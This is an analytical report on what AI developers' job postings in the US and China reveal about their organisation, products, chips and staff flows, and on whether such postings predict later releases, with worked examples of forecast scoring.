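The research group Epoch AI published the two most detailed studies of AI developers' job postings. Denain and Hutcheson covered OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, using postings from early March 2026. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covered DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba in June.

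### How to analyse a careers page

The basic method has five steps:

1. Collect every open role from each company's careers page.
2. Remove duplicates, and decide how to count a job that the company offers in several cities.
3. Assign each role to a category, such as research, sales or hardware.
4. Divide the number of roles in each category by the total to get its share.
5. Read the unusual postings in full.

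Each step involves choices that can change the result. For their map of Chinese AI jobs, Wu and colleagues split each posting equally among the cities it listed, so a job open in Beijing and Shanghai counted as half a posting in each. Taking roles straight from employers' hiring software avoids the biases of a hand-picked job board, but it misses employers whose systems are closed to outsiders, according to *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a count of AI safety jobs.

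Even one type of job can be hard to classify. A forward-deployed engineer works with a customer to get the developer's software running in the customer's business. *The Agent Doesn't Sell Itself*, a job board's analysis of start-ups that build AI agents, counted 146 of these roles by department but 125 by job title.

A count of job postings made on one day includes too many slow or permanent vacancies and misses many that the company filled quickly. Half of new US postings across all industries disappear within 28 days, according to MobiusEngine Jobs' *What job postings say about work*. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* counted 749 open roles at OpenAI on 21 August 2026, and the ten oldest were 1.8 to 3.2 years old. A daily archive avoids this sampling problem by letting a monitor count the postings that appeared each month. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* now includes one for Anthropic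 and OpenAI.

### Why a share can fall while hiring rises

Measuring each job category as a share of a company's openings lets us compare companies of different sizes, but a category's share falls whenever the other categories grow faster. Suppose a developer has 150 open roles, 30 of them in research, and a year later has 600, with 60 in research. Research has dropped from 20% of openings to 10%, although the company is trying to fill twice as many research jobs.

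In March 2026, research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and only 7% at OpenAI, but these shares don't show that either company was cutting back on research. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, a *Fortune* article, Nolan (2026) cites the data company Zeki's finding that research and engineering staff had been growing by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. Zeki's category includes engineers as well as researchers, but growth that fast is hard to reconcile with cutbacks in research.

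Engineers' share of hiring can also rise while the number hired falls. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2026) found that engineers made up 55% of hiring at 12 large technology companies, up from 46% in 2019. But those companies hired 11% fewer engineers than in 2019, because they had cut total hiring by 25%.

Anyone reporting shares should therefore report totals too. Denain and Hutcheson don't give a total for OpenAI, but they say its 21 chip roles made up 3% of its openings, which implies about 700 openings (600 to 840, allowing for rounding). With a total of 700, OpenAI had about 50 open research roles and about 200 in sales and related work.

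### Organisation: more jobs in sales

In the year to March 2026, go-to-market roles (jobs in sales, marketing or helping customers adopt a product) rose from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI, becoming the largest category at both companies.

Part of the increase came from technical staff who help customers put AI to use, such as forward-deployed engineers. Their share rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. The share of more conventional sales and marketing jobs rose from 12% to 20% at Anthropic and from 7% to 11% at OpenAI. So these technical roles account for most of the increase at OpenAI but less than half of it at Anthropic.

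Denain and Hutcheson take the demand for these engineers as a sign that customers struggle to make full use of the products. That may be right, but a company that is quickly gaining customers would need more of these engineers anyway. Other reporting also points to growing demand. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI, Anthropic hire engineers who can code and communicate with customers*, which relays a 2025 *Financial Times* report, OpenAI planned to have about 50 forward-deployed engineers that year and Anthropic planned to make its applied AI team five times larger.

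Job locations also suggest where the companies expect to find customers. Just over half of each company's advertised sales roles were in the United States. Anthropic had a larger share in Europe (29%, against 21% for OpenAI), and OpenAI had a larger share in Asia-Pacific (24% against 19%). Neither was advertising any in China, the Middle East, Latin America or Africa. Denain and Hutcheson infer that the United States was the main market for both, but they couldn't check this because neither company disclosed its revenue by region.

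Wu and colleagues could make a similar check for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of Z.ai's go-to-market postings were for selling to businesses, while most of MiniMax's were for marketing. The companies' finances fit this pattern. In 2025, Z.ai earned 73.7% of its revenue from running models on its customers' infrastructure, and MiniMax earned about 70% from consumer products. MiniMax was also recruiting in San Francisco, London, Dubai and many other cities, and earned 73% of its revenue abroad, compared with 9.8% for Z.ai. These results are encouraging for the method, but the test wasn't blind because the revenue figures were already available.

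Sales postings are much less useful when a developer belongs to a larger company. Google's sales staff sell DeepMind's models, so DeepMind has little need to hire its own. ByteDance and Alibaba may also handle sales for their AI teams. Only one of DeepSeek's 47 postings was for a sales role.

The Chinese study also compared how much experience employers ask for. US developers asked for 5.5 years on average and Chinese developers for 1.6, counting postings that don't mention experience as requiring none. Among postings that give a figure, the Chinese average rises to 3.4 years and the US average stays at 5.5. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from counting unstated requirements as zero.

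Wu and colleagues also found that Chinese jobs were more spread out. Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai appeared in 93% of the postings that gave a location, whereas about 85% of the US developers' jobs were in San Francisco alone. The US figure may cover only some types of role. Based on the March shares, sales roles outside the United States made up about 13% of all openings at OpenAI and 15% at Anthropic, so if the 85% covered every job, nearly all the others would have had to be in San Francisco.

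### Why another count gave different numbers

A newsletter post, *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, found that go-to-market roles made up about 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and found hardware roles only at DeepMind. The post is undated, but its data probably come from around New Year 2026, about two months before Epoch AI's. Its author did the analysis "over the holiday" and describes DeepMind's 2025 robotics work in the past tense.

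*What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an anonymous count from May 2026, is too thinly documented to rely on alone but is useful as a cross-check.

| Open roles | 708-role count, around New Year 2026 | Denain and Hutcheson, March 2026 | Anonymous count, May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, go-to-market | about 40% | 31% | about 30% |
| OpenAI, go-to-market | about 40% | 28% | 29% |
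| OpenAI, research | 7 roles | 7%, or about 50 roles | no figure |
| OpenAI, hardware | none | 21 on chips, 15 on a device | 60 roles |

Timing could explain some of the difference, but probably not much. For timing to explain the difference, go-to-market roles would have had to reach 40% of openings at both companies and then fall by about ten percentage points within two months, in a year when their share was rising overall.

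Differences in how jobs are classified could explain more of the gap. The newsletter's go-to-market category includes sales, marketing, partnerships, solutions architects and forward-deployed engineers, which sounds close to Epoch AI's. But many of these jobs could go in either of two categories. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts a job as AI development if it needs specialised skills and contributes directly to building AI systems, including applications. Many forward-deployed engineers would meet that definition. Moving all the technical adoption roles out of go-to-market would cut the category's share at OpenAI in March from 28% to 11%. Chime's *Anthropic and OpenAI are hiring GTM roles* also used a narrower definition and put the share at around 20% for both companies.

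The missing hardware roles also seem to result from how the newsletter classified jobs. It counted no hardware roles at OpenAI, yet it used OpenAI's postings for camera and connectivity engineers to predict that the company would reveal a consumer device. It probably classified those jobs as software. For example, one OpenAI posting that Denain and Hutcheson found was for a "Camera ISP Software Engineer".

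The newsletter probably also missed some postings. It found 708 roles at three companies combined, while OpenAI alone had about 700 in March. Growth could explain some of the difference, but the newsletter also reported that OpenAI's alignment team wasn't publicly hiring. FirstIn's list of OpenAI's oldest postings includes one for an alignment researcher from about August 2024, which was open when the newsletter made its count unless OpenAI had taken it down for a while.

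Missing postings would also distort the shares. If the newsletter had missed 30% of OpenAI's openings, none of them in go-to-market, a true go-to-market share of 28% would have come out as 40%. The count may also have missed most of OpenAI's research postings, which is a simpler explanation for why it found so few than the newsletter's suggestion that OpenAI's research phase was over and it was concentrating on products.

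Because of these differences, a monitor shouldn't build a trend by combining figures from different analysts. Epoch AI's finding that go-to-market roles grew over a year is more reliable than any single estimate of their share, if Epoch AI classified the jobs the same way at both dates.

### Products: a device, robots and glasses

Job postings for an existing product are hard to interpret because a new engineer might improve an old feature or build a new one. In March, OpenAI listed ten roles for its coding tool, Codex, and Anthropic listed five for its competing tool, Claude Code. These postings show little more than that both companies were still working on the tools. Postings are more informative when they list skills that a company's current products don't need.

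OpenAI had 15 open roles for a consumer device. One posting described a camera system for a portable, battery-powered product. Another was for a researcher to get AI models running on the device itself, and a third mentioned custom chips. Two hardware and operations jobs in Singapore suggested that OpenAI was preparing to manufacture something. Each posting could have another explanation, but together they make it very likely that OpenAI was working on a portable device with a camera and some built-in AI. A custom chip is less certain, because the evidence for it comes largely from one posting.

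The postings also revealed work on robots. OpenAI had seven robotics roles, which involved training robots in simulation and suggested that some robots might have soft parts. DeepMind's nine robotics roles pointed to a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. DeepMind was also hiring two people to work on glasses that overlay digital content on the wearer's view, with voice commands as a likely way to control them.

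In China, ByteDance and Alibaba were recruiting for robotics and wearable devices, and Alibaba also wanted someone to develop a voice assistant for cars. DeepSeek and Moonshot were recruiting mainly for work on language models and products built on them. One DeepSeek job was to develop an "agent harness", the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks.

Denain and Hutcheson concluded from Anthropic's postings that it was focusing on its core products. The evidence is weaker here because it depends partly on jobs that Anthropic wasn't advertising. Anthropic was also looking for a product manager to create entirely new product categories and another to develop consumer products. Neither posting specifies what those products might be.

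### Inputs: chips, data centres and training data

OpenAI's 21 chip roles showed that it was still investing in its own hardware five months after announcing a chip with Broadcom. Anthropic had no such roles in March. That may have changed, since a headline from The Information, a technology news site, reports talks with Samsung about making a custom chip for Anthropic.

Anthropic's job postings suggest that it sets the requirements for its data centres and leaves much of the design and construction to partners. It wanted a mechanical engineer to direct outside firms' cooling designs, and had three openings for lawyers to negotiate data-centre contracts.

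The postings also indicated how developers get training data. Anthropic builds its own training environments and has a team that manages outside vendors, so it probably buys some environments too. OpenAI was hiring researchers to train models using simulators, synthetic feedback and self-play, in which a model learns by competing or interacting with copies of itself.

xAI had 27 openings connected with human data, which suggests that it employs its own staff to label examples for training. The other three developers had no dedicated labelling roles, but they also rely on human labelling. They tend to outsource it or keep the hiring less visible, so this is a case where a lack of postings doesn't mean a lack of activity.

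Job postings can show which chips Chinese developers use, which is especially interesting because US export controls restrict what they can buy. A ByteDance posting for someone to speed up its language models required experience with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and with another tool made for Nvidia chips. That is strong evidence that ByteDance runs its models on Nvidia chips. In a second posting, ByteDance preferred applicants who knew about Ascend and Cambricon, two lines of Chinese chips, so the company was at least exploring alternatives.

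Z.ai went further and stated in a posting that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips. But GLM-Image has 16 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues estimate that Z.ai's largest models are 10 to 100 times bigger. Their best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pretrain big ones. That seems reasonable, but the postings can't confirm it.

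Chinese start-ups were also moving into data centres. DeepSeek advertised a data-centre operations job in Inner Mongolia, and MiniMax wanted engineers to help build its own facilities. Moonshot was recruiting people to buy cloud computing and data-centre capacity, and one of its postings described combining the two.

Wu and colleagues could not tell from the postings how much computing power any of the companies had or how close they were to replacing Nvidia. They also found nothing in them about renting chips in foreign data centres, which is one way around the export controls. These details matter most for estimating what a developer can train, but a job posting for a data-centre engineer need not reveal any of them.

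### Organisation: who joins and who leaves

Job postings show whom a company wants to hire but not whom it hires or loses. Some data companies estimate hires and departures from public staff profiles.

SignalFire (2025), using a database of more than 650 million people, reported that Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, these figures are the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later. The two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind means little, especially since Anthropic was founded in 2021 and had few staff.

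In *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, Nolan (2025) reports that SignalFire also found engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. For DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. Such ratios can mislead if one company is much larger. If 1% of a company with 2,000 engineers moved to a company with 200, and 1% of the smaller company's engineers moved the other way, the ratio would be 10 to 1 even though engineers at both were equally likely to switch. SignalFire acknowledged that DeepMind's larger, long-serving team explained part of the result.

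Zeki's figures are more recent. They are based on public information from August 2026 and cover 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, Meta hired 3 people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Anthropic hired 22.

Fast growth raises this ratio even if staff are no more loyal. Suppose each company lost staff equal to 10% of its starting headcount every year. At the growth rates Zeki reports, Anthropic would then hire about 16 people for each one who left, OpenAI about 11 and DeepMind about 4. Anthropic's actual ratio is higher than this and the other two companies' ratios are lower, so Anthropic does seem better at keeping people. But much of the gap comes from how quickly it is growing. (The comparison is rough because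 the growth rates and the ratios cover different periods.)

Anthropic was also the most common destination for people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months. It hired 25% of them, while Meta hired 21% and OpenAI hired 14%.

Zeki also found that specialists in language models and systems that handle several kinds of data made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind but only 15.6% of those who joined. DeepMind probably still gained more of these specialists than it lost, although Nolan describes the change as a net loss. If two people joined for each one who left, 100 departures would include about 19 of these specialists, while 200 arrivals would include about 31. DeepMind's expertise was shifting towards other fields, including robotics, where its job postings had also shown new hiring.

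Staff profiles can miss changes inside a company. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the people who wrote its original paper on AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and that some had moved to work on its Gemini models. A researcher who changes teams may never update a public profile, and the company doesn't need to post a job. Profiles also can't always separate an AI team from its parent company. SignalFire left Meta's AI division out of its 2026 analysis of AI developers because LinkedIn doesn't list it as a separate entity.

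That analysis grouped OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and three smaller developers together. Human resources and recruitment made up 9.2% of their staff, finance 5.1% and legal work 2.3%, all larger shares than at large technology companies. This is consistent with the job postings, which suggest that research groups are turning into large commercial businesses, but the combined figures don't show which of the six developers had changed most.

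Developers sometimes publish better information themselves. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that the company has been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions, and that its managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. An outsider could look for the same trend in the experience Anthropic's postings require, but would need postings from several dates, whereas Epoch AI's average of 5.5 years comes from a single day.

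### Capabilities: mostly hints about goals

A job posting can show what a developer wants its models to do, as the one for Anthropic's Universes team did, but it rarely shows how well the models do it. Z.ai's posting about GLM-Image was unusually specific about what the company had achieved, but the model was already public.

Postings for safety jobs are just as hard to interpret. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that Anthropic was hiring specialists to prevent catastrophic misuse of its models. A spokesperson said the job descriptions name the exact harm because recruiting the right people requires it, and that such experts test systems before release. The postings therefore show which dangers Anthropic is preparing for, but not why. It might advertise the same job because a model has already shown a dangerous ability, because staff expect the next model to, or because it wants to rule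 the possibility out.

Staff numbers are also becoming a poorer guide to how much research a developer can do. By August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to Wilmers and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. A developer could use agents to speed up its research considerably without advertising more research jobs.

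## Do job postings predict what a company does next?

A company that advertises more jobs tends to grow faster over the following year. Predicting which product or model it will release is much harder. In early 2026, analysts used job postings to make a few checkable predictions about AI developers. They were right about OpenAI's hardware, though most of that was already in the news, and wrong about Anthropic's chips. They did not predict Claude Mythos Preview, the model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic announced weeks later.

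### Hiring and company growth

The most direct evidence comes from accounting research on public companies. In *Are Online Job Postings Informative to Investors?*, Gutierrez, Lourie and colleagues (2019) tested whether changes in a company's number of job postings were followed by changes in its performance. Their sample covered 2,255 companies from August 2007 to December 2016, or more than 2.8 million trading days when each company's days are counted separately, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article *Savvy Investors Look to Job Postings to Predict a Company’s Performance* (Maxey, 2020). The job counts came from LinkUp, a search engine that copies listings from employers' own websites.

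Companies that increased their job postings later had faster growth in staff, overheads, sales and earnings. LinkUp's *The Market Reaction to Job Listing Data* quotes the paper as measuring this growth one year ahead. LinkUp sells the data, so it has an interest in the result. The link between postings and growth was stronger when a company was probably adding staff rather than just replacing people who had left.

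Stock returns also tended to be higher in the two trading days around an increase in postings, and lower around a decrease. This held when the researchers left out days with earnings announcements or major filings, and when they allowed for the number and tone of news articles about the company. Investors therefore seem to have learned something from job postings that they weren't getting from the news. The reaction was concentrated in the study's later years, 2012 to 2016.

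These are averages over thousands of companies, so any one company can be an exception. Alex Nekrasov, one of the researchers, told Maxey that an overconfident chief executive may hire for growth that never comes. The study also predicts how much a company will grow, which is useful for tracking a developer's organisation but not for learning what it will sell.

Two other studies looked specifically at AI skills, in companies that mostly use AI and don't build frontier models. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues) measured investment in AI from employees' résumés. Companies that invested more grew faster, mainly by creating new products. *AI Adoption and Firm Performance* (Alekseeva, Giné and colleagues, 2020), a preliminary paper, used job postings. Companies that asked for more AI skills tended to be larger and to invest more, but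 they weren't reliably more productive. Sales grew faster at companies that wanted managers with AI skills, while demand for IT specialists with AI skills had no robust link to company performance.

That last result weakens the case for tracking technical vacancies, but it isn't decisive. A specialist can help build an important product that takes years to affect sales. Résumés record people a company has already hired, so they are a better guide than postings to what it can build.

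### Would job postings have revealed machine learning early?

Job postings might be more useful for predicting the rise of a whole technology. In *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) used them to look for general-purpose technologies. These technologies, such as electricity and the internet, are widely used, keep improving and lead to inventions in other industries. The researchers analysed 202 million US job postings from January 2010 to October 2019, collected by the company that is now Lightcast. They chose 21 technologies that had appeared on Gartner's hype-cycle charts and were also listed as skills in the job data.

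They measured four things for each technology:

- how evenly its job postings were spread across industries
- how many of its postings were for research jobs
- what share of its postings were for research jobs
- how evenly those research postings were spread across industries

By 2019, machine learning was near the top on all four measures. It had the most research postings of any technology, and more than 10% of its postings were for research. In 2010, few industries were hiring for it yet, so an analyst using the same method would have overlooked it. Goldfarb and colleagues point out that the commercial promise of deep learning became clear only two years later, after the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. The method did identify machine learning by 2019, but the technology's importance was already obvious by then. The measures changed fairly steadily between 2010 and 2019, so machine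 learning didn't suddenly stand out in any single year.

The postings helped predict patents. Technologies with more research postings, and with postings spread over more industries, had more patents granted five years later, even after allowing for how many they had at the start. Patents took about three years to be granted, so a posting five years before the grant came roughly two years before the application. The application would normally have stayed confidential for another 18 months, so outsiders could have read the posting about three and a half years before they could read the application.

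This evidence is weaker than 202 million postings might suggest, because the test has only about 100 data points. It reduces the postings to yearly figures for 20 technologies (the researchers dropped polymer science because its keyword was too generic) and covers patents granted from 2015 to 2019. Each technology's figures also change slowly, but the statistical method treats the years as independent, so the result is probably less certain than it looks.

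The test also compares technologies with one another within each year. So it can show that a technology with many research jobs will probably have more patents than one with few, but not when a technology will advance suddenly or which company will make the advance.

### How jobs spread after an invention

Economists have also used job postings to follow technologies that already exist. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024) searched US patents filed from 1976 to 2014 for phrases of up to three words that appeared in several influential patents but in none before 1970. They used Wikipedia to remove phrases that didn't describe a technology, such as "climate change", which left 1,286 technologies. They then found 51 million job postings from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned at least one of them.

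Jobs involving a new technology spread slowly across the United States. The geographic concentration of its job postings fell by 18.5% in the decade after the technology emerged, and at that rate the postings would take more than 50 years to spread evenly. When a technology first emerged, 57.1% of its job postings required a degree. That share fell by about 0.23 percentage points a year, to around 50% after three decades.

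These changes are too slow to help predict a model release a few months away. The list of technologies also depends on hindsight, since it includes only phrases from patents that later inventors cited heavily. The study therefore can't show how many technologies attracted a burst of early hiring and then faded, which a forecaster would need to know.

Kalyani and colleagues separated jobs that involve using a technology from jobs that involve researching, developing or producing it. Jobs using the technology spread more widely, while the others stayed concentrated for decades around the places that pioneered it. The same distinction is useful for reading careers pages, because a developer that wants an accountant who can use AI agents isn't necessarily hiring anyone to improve them.

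They also warn that a technology can become so common that employers stop mentioning it. If a developer's postings no longer mention reinforcement learning, for example, the company may have abandoned it or may now expect every researcher to know it.

### Scoring the predictions from early 2026

Later events can be compared with three conclusions in Denain and Hutcheson's March 2026 study and a prediction in *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*.

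| Conclusion or prediction | Already public? | Later events | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI is working on a portable device with a camera | yes, reported on 20 February 2026 | reports in July describe a movable speaker with a camera and battery | supported by reports |
| OpenAI is designing its own chips | yes, announced in October 2025 | OpenAI presented its Jalapeño chip in June 2026 | confirmed |
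| Anthropic has no chip programme of its own | no | Anthropic confirmed on 5 August 2026 that it was building a chip team | wrong within five months |
| OpenAI will reveal consumer hardware within 6 to 12 months (made around New Year 2026) | partly, through leaks | OpenAI reportedly planned to unveil the device in 2026 | depends on the launch date |

#### OpenAI's device

About two weeks before Epoch AI collected its job postings, MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed a report from The Information that OpenAI was developing a speaker with a built-in camera, due in early 2027. The report was more specific than the postings, which suggested that the device had a camera and a battery, but not that it was a speaker.

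Someone reading the job boards could have learned about the camera before that report, because one copy of OpenAI's camera posting is dated 23 December 2025, two months earlier. The posting may not have been the first public clue, though, since the newsletter mentioned recent "leaks" about OpenAI's hardware around the same time.

Later reports fit the postings well. *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a July Bloomberg report that the device has a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own. *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to show it in 2026 and release it in 2027, though the schedule could change. If the schedule holds, the camera posting will have had a lead time of more than a year, longer than that of any of the four well-known patents compared earlier.

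The credit the postings deserve depends on what outsiders already knew. OpenAI made the project public in 2025, when it announced that it was buying io, the hardware start-up of former Apple designer Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026). Anyone who knew about the purchase would already have expected a device, so the postings could only add details about it.

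#### Chips at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's chip programme was easy to predict because the company had announced it five months before the postings study. In June 2026, OpenAI presented Jalapeño, a chip it developed with Broadcom for running finished models. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) reports that the design took nine months, partly because the companies used AI to automate some of the work. The design was probably finished or nearly finished by March, because a chip has to be manufactured before it can be presented. Many of the 21 chip roles OpenAI was advertising in March may therefore have been for later chips, and the June launch is not evidence about those.

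Anthropic is the more useful test because the conclusion could easily have been wrong, and it turned out to be. Denain and Hutcheson found no chip roles at Anthropic and stated as a fact that it wasn't developing its own chips. They don't say whether they had any evidence besides the postings. The claim may have been true in early March, but the first reports of a possible chip appeared in April, and in early July The Information reported talks with Samsung about manufacturing one. A month later, Anthropic confirmed that it was building a chip design team. *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (Wang, 2026) describes the plan as a response to a shortage of processors.

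In this case, the chip posting that journalists cited in August was recent and appeared about four months after the first news reports. A company that is still deciding whether to design a chip can rely on a few executives and outside partners, and has no jobs to advertise until it decides to go ahead.

Companies also do much of their hiring without a vacancy that appears in the data. Workshift's *Job Postings Aren't Jobs* cites a finding by the economist Steven Davis and colleagues that US workplaces with no vacancies at the end of a month make more than 40% of the next month's hires. Some of those employers must have opened and filled a job within the month, and a daily archive of postings would include many of those jobs. Others hired through contacts or approached people directly, and no archive of postings would show those hires.

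Once Anthropic did advertise, its postings gave many details that the earlier reports hadn't. According to 卜's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic确认组建自研AI芯片团队，采用“多芯片”策略支撑Claude扩张*, Anthropic wanted engineers who had taken a chip design all the way to production and could make major decisions without a large organisation behind them. That suggests the team was still small. The salary range was $320,000 to $485,000. SiliconANGLE found that Anthropic also planned to build simulations in which Claude could learn to check chip designs for errors. A monitor could learn from these postings about both Anthropic's chip supply and a skill it wanted its models to have.

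#### Robots, glasses and a jobs platform

Denain and Hutcheson's other conclusions about products are poor tests of whether job postings predict what a company does next. The two researchers found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were working on robots, DeepMind on glasses, and OpenAI on a jobs platform that would train people, certify their skills and match them with employers.

Most of this work was already public. DeepMind had launched its Gemini Robotics models in 2025, and Google had demonstrated prototype glasses that May. OpenAI had been openly hiring for robotics since January 2025 and had announced the jobs platform that September. If any of these products succeeds, it will therefore be weak evidence that job postings predict what a company does next.

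The conclusions are also hard to refute, because Denain and Hutcheson described what the companies were working on and didn't predict when any of them would release a product. OpenAI could recruit for all seven of its robotics roles and cancel the project after three years, and the study would still be correct.

### The newsletter's predictions

Unlike most analyses of job postings, the newsletter set a deadline for its predictions. Its author listed what to expect from each developer over the next 6 to 12 months, a period ending around New Year 2027. But only the prediction about the consumer device is specific enough to score easily.

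Most of the other predictions would come true in almost any year. The author expected Anthropic's revenue to surge, DeepMind to make major research breakthroughs and OpenAI to launch various products and partnerships, but gave no figures or probabilities, and all of these things were already happening. The prediction that Gemini might improve its "emotional/personality capabilities" is closer to being useful, but the author doesn't define an improvement, so two fair-minded people could disagree about whether it happened.

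The newsletter counted none of OpenAI's hardware roles, which probably also affected its forecast, since that included a consumer device but no chip. OpenAI presented its Jalapeño chip about six months later. Anyone who had read OpenAI's announcement the previous October would have predicted its work on chips better than someone relying on this count.

### The model that the postings study missed

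Claude Mythos Preview is a harder test because it concerns a capability. Anthropic announced the model in early April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. The company had already used the model internally for at least six weeks, so it was probably in use when Epoch AI collected Anthropic's job postings in early March.

In their account of those postings, Denain and Hutcheson describe Anthropic as focusing on improvements to its core products. The newsletter, written a couple of months earlier, predicted that Anthropic would make progress on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on honesty features. Neither account mentions hacking, so readers of both would have had no reason to expect a leap in hacking ability.

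The closest thing to a clue was Anthropic's hiring for training environments, including on the Universes team, which trains models on long, realistic tasks. Finding and exploiting a software flaw is often a long task, so these jobs are consistent with what happened. But they are equally consistent with improvements in coding or office work, or with no improvement at all. Two of Anthropic's ten government sales roles focused on national security, which shows that Anthropic was interested in those customers but not what its next model could do for them.

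Neither analysis was designed to find signs of hacking ability, so an individual posting could have contained a better clue that both missed. A researcher could check by searching an archive for every Anthropic posting from the year before April 2026 that mentions exploits, vulnerabilities or offensive security, and seeing whether the number rose or the descriptions changed. The mere presence of such postings would be weak evidence, because Anthropic had been testing its models for hacking ability for years and would have needed security researchers for that whether or not the next model was much better.

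Even a clear rise in postings for security researchers would be ambiguous. The company might have wanted them because staff had seen what the new model could do, or because it was worried about attacks on its own systems. To show that postings can warn of a new capability, a monitor would need to find several cases in which hiring changed before the capability appeared, and check how often similar changes were followed by no new capability.

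### DeepMind's world models

It is easy to find earlier cases where job postings predicted what a company did next. In January 2025, DeepMind was recruiting for a new team to build large models that simulate the world. The advertised work included generating interactive scenes in real time. Seven months later, DeepMind announced Genie 3, a model that generates a virtual environment from a text description as the user moves around in it.

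This prediction is less impressive than it looks, because DeepMind had already published two versions of Genie in 2024, the second only a month before it began advertising the jobs. Someone who had never seen the postings would have expected a third. The postings did add useful evidence that DeepMind was putting more people on the work and wanted the model to respond in real time. They didn't include a date, and a team that was still recruiting in January may have contributed only part of a model announced in August.

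### Why remembered successes are misleading

People usually find cases like Genie 3 by starting with a product and looking back for the job postings that preceded it. They are likely to find some, because large projects need staff and developers advertise for many kinds of work. This method doesn't show how often sets of job postings lead to products, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

The share of new products preceded by relevant job postings can be very different from the share of predictions based on postings that turn out to be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst looks back at ten new products and finds relevant postings before nine of them, which is 90% coverage. Suppose also that 60 groups of postings seemed to point to a new product over the same period, and only nine of them led to one. Someone who had predicted a product from every group would have been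 right 15% of the time, an error rate of 85%.

The 51 failures in this example would be hard to find afterwards. Companies rarely announce that they have cancelled a project they never made public. Once they take down the postings, nobody can count the failures unless somebody kept a copy. Journalists also have much more reason to write about a job posting that foreshadowed a famous product than about one that didn't lead to a product.

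Having many forecasters makes this worse. If 100 people each make five predictions from careers pages, and each prediction has a 5% chance of coming true by luck, about 25 will. Readers will mostly hear about those 25. The people who made them may believe they have a reliable method, especially if they have forgotten their other predictions.

Even an honestly kept record can overstate how well the method works if most of its predictions were easy. Two of the conclusions about OpenAI in the table above have held up so far, but both concerned projects that were already public. The conclusion about Anthropic's chips, drawn before the answer was known, poorly predicted the following months. Three cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest it may be worth keeping easy predictions separate from hard ones.

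### What a fair test would record in advance

A fair test would start with an archive of every job posting from the chosen developers, with its full text and the date it first appeared. The archive has to include ordinary postings as well as striking ones, so that nobody can choose the evidence after seeing the result.

The forecaster would then write down each prediction before the outcome is known, with a deadline and a probability. For example, a stranger could score "By 31 December 2027, OpenAI will publicly demonstrate a robot that it designed (40%)", but "OpenAI is betting on robotics" is too vague. The record should state what counts as confirmation, such as an announcement by the company or reports from two separate news organisations. It should also include predictions that something won't happen, because the absence of chip roles from Anthropic's job postings led to the clearest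 mistake of 2026.

As with patents, a second forecaster would have to answer the same questions using only news reports, research papers and company announcements.

One could compare the two using the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of each event and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

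Suppose that in March 2026 both forecasters had estimated two probabilities for the rest of the year: that OpenAI would present a custom chip, and that Anthropic would confirm it was designing one. Both events happened, but the probabilities below are invented.

| Forecaster | OpenAI chip | Anthropic chip programme | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With job postings | 95% | 10% | 0.41 |
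| Without job postings | 90% | 30% | 0.25 |

In this example the postings make the forecast worse. They slightly raise the forecaster's confidence in something that was already likely, and they make the forecaster too confident that Anthropic isn't working on a chip. Postings could easily help with other questions. If the two forecasters had been asked before February whether OpenAI's device would have a camera, the one who had seen the camera posting would probably have done better.

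The test would need several dozen questions to distinguish skill from luck. A forecaster who guesses at random on ten yes-or-no questions has about a 17% chance of getting at least seven right. On 50 questions, the chance of getting at least 35 right is about 0.3%. The questions would also need to be reasonably independent, because ten predictions about the same OpenAI device could all fail together if the company cancelled it.

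## How do companies hide or blur their hiring plans?

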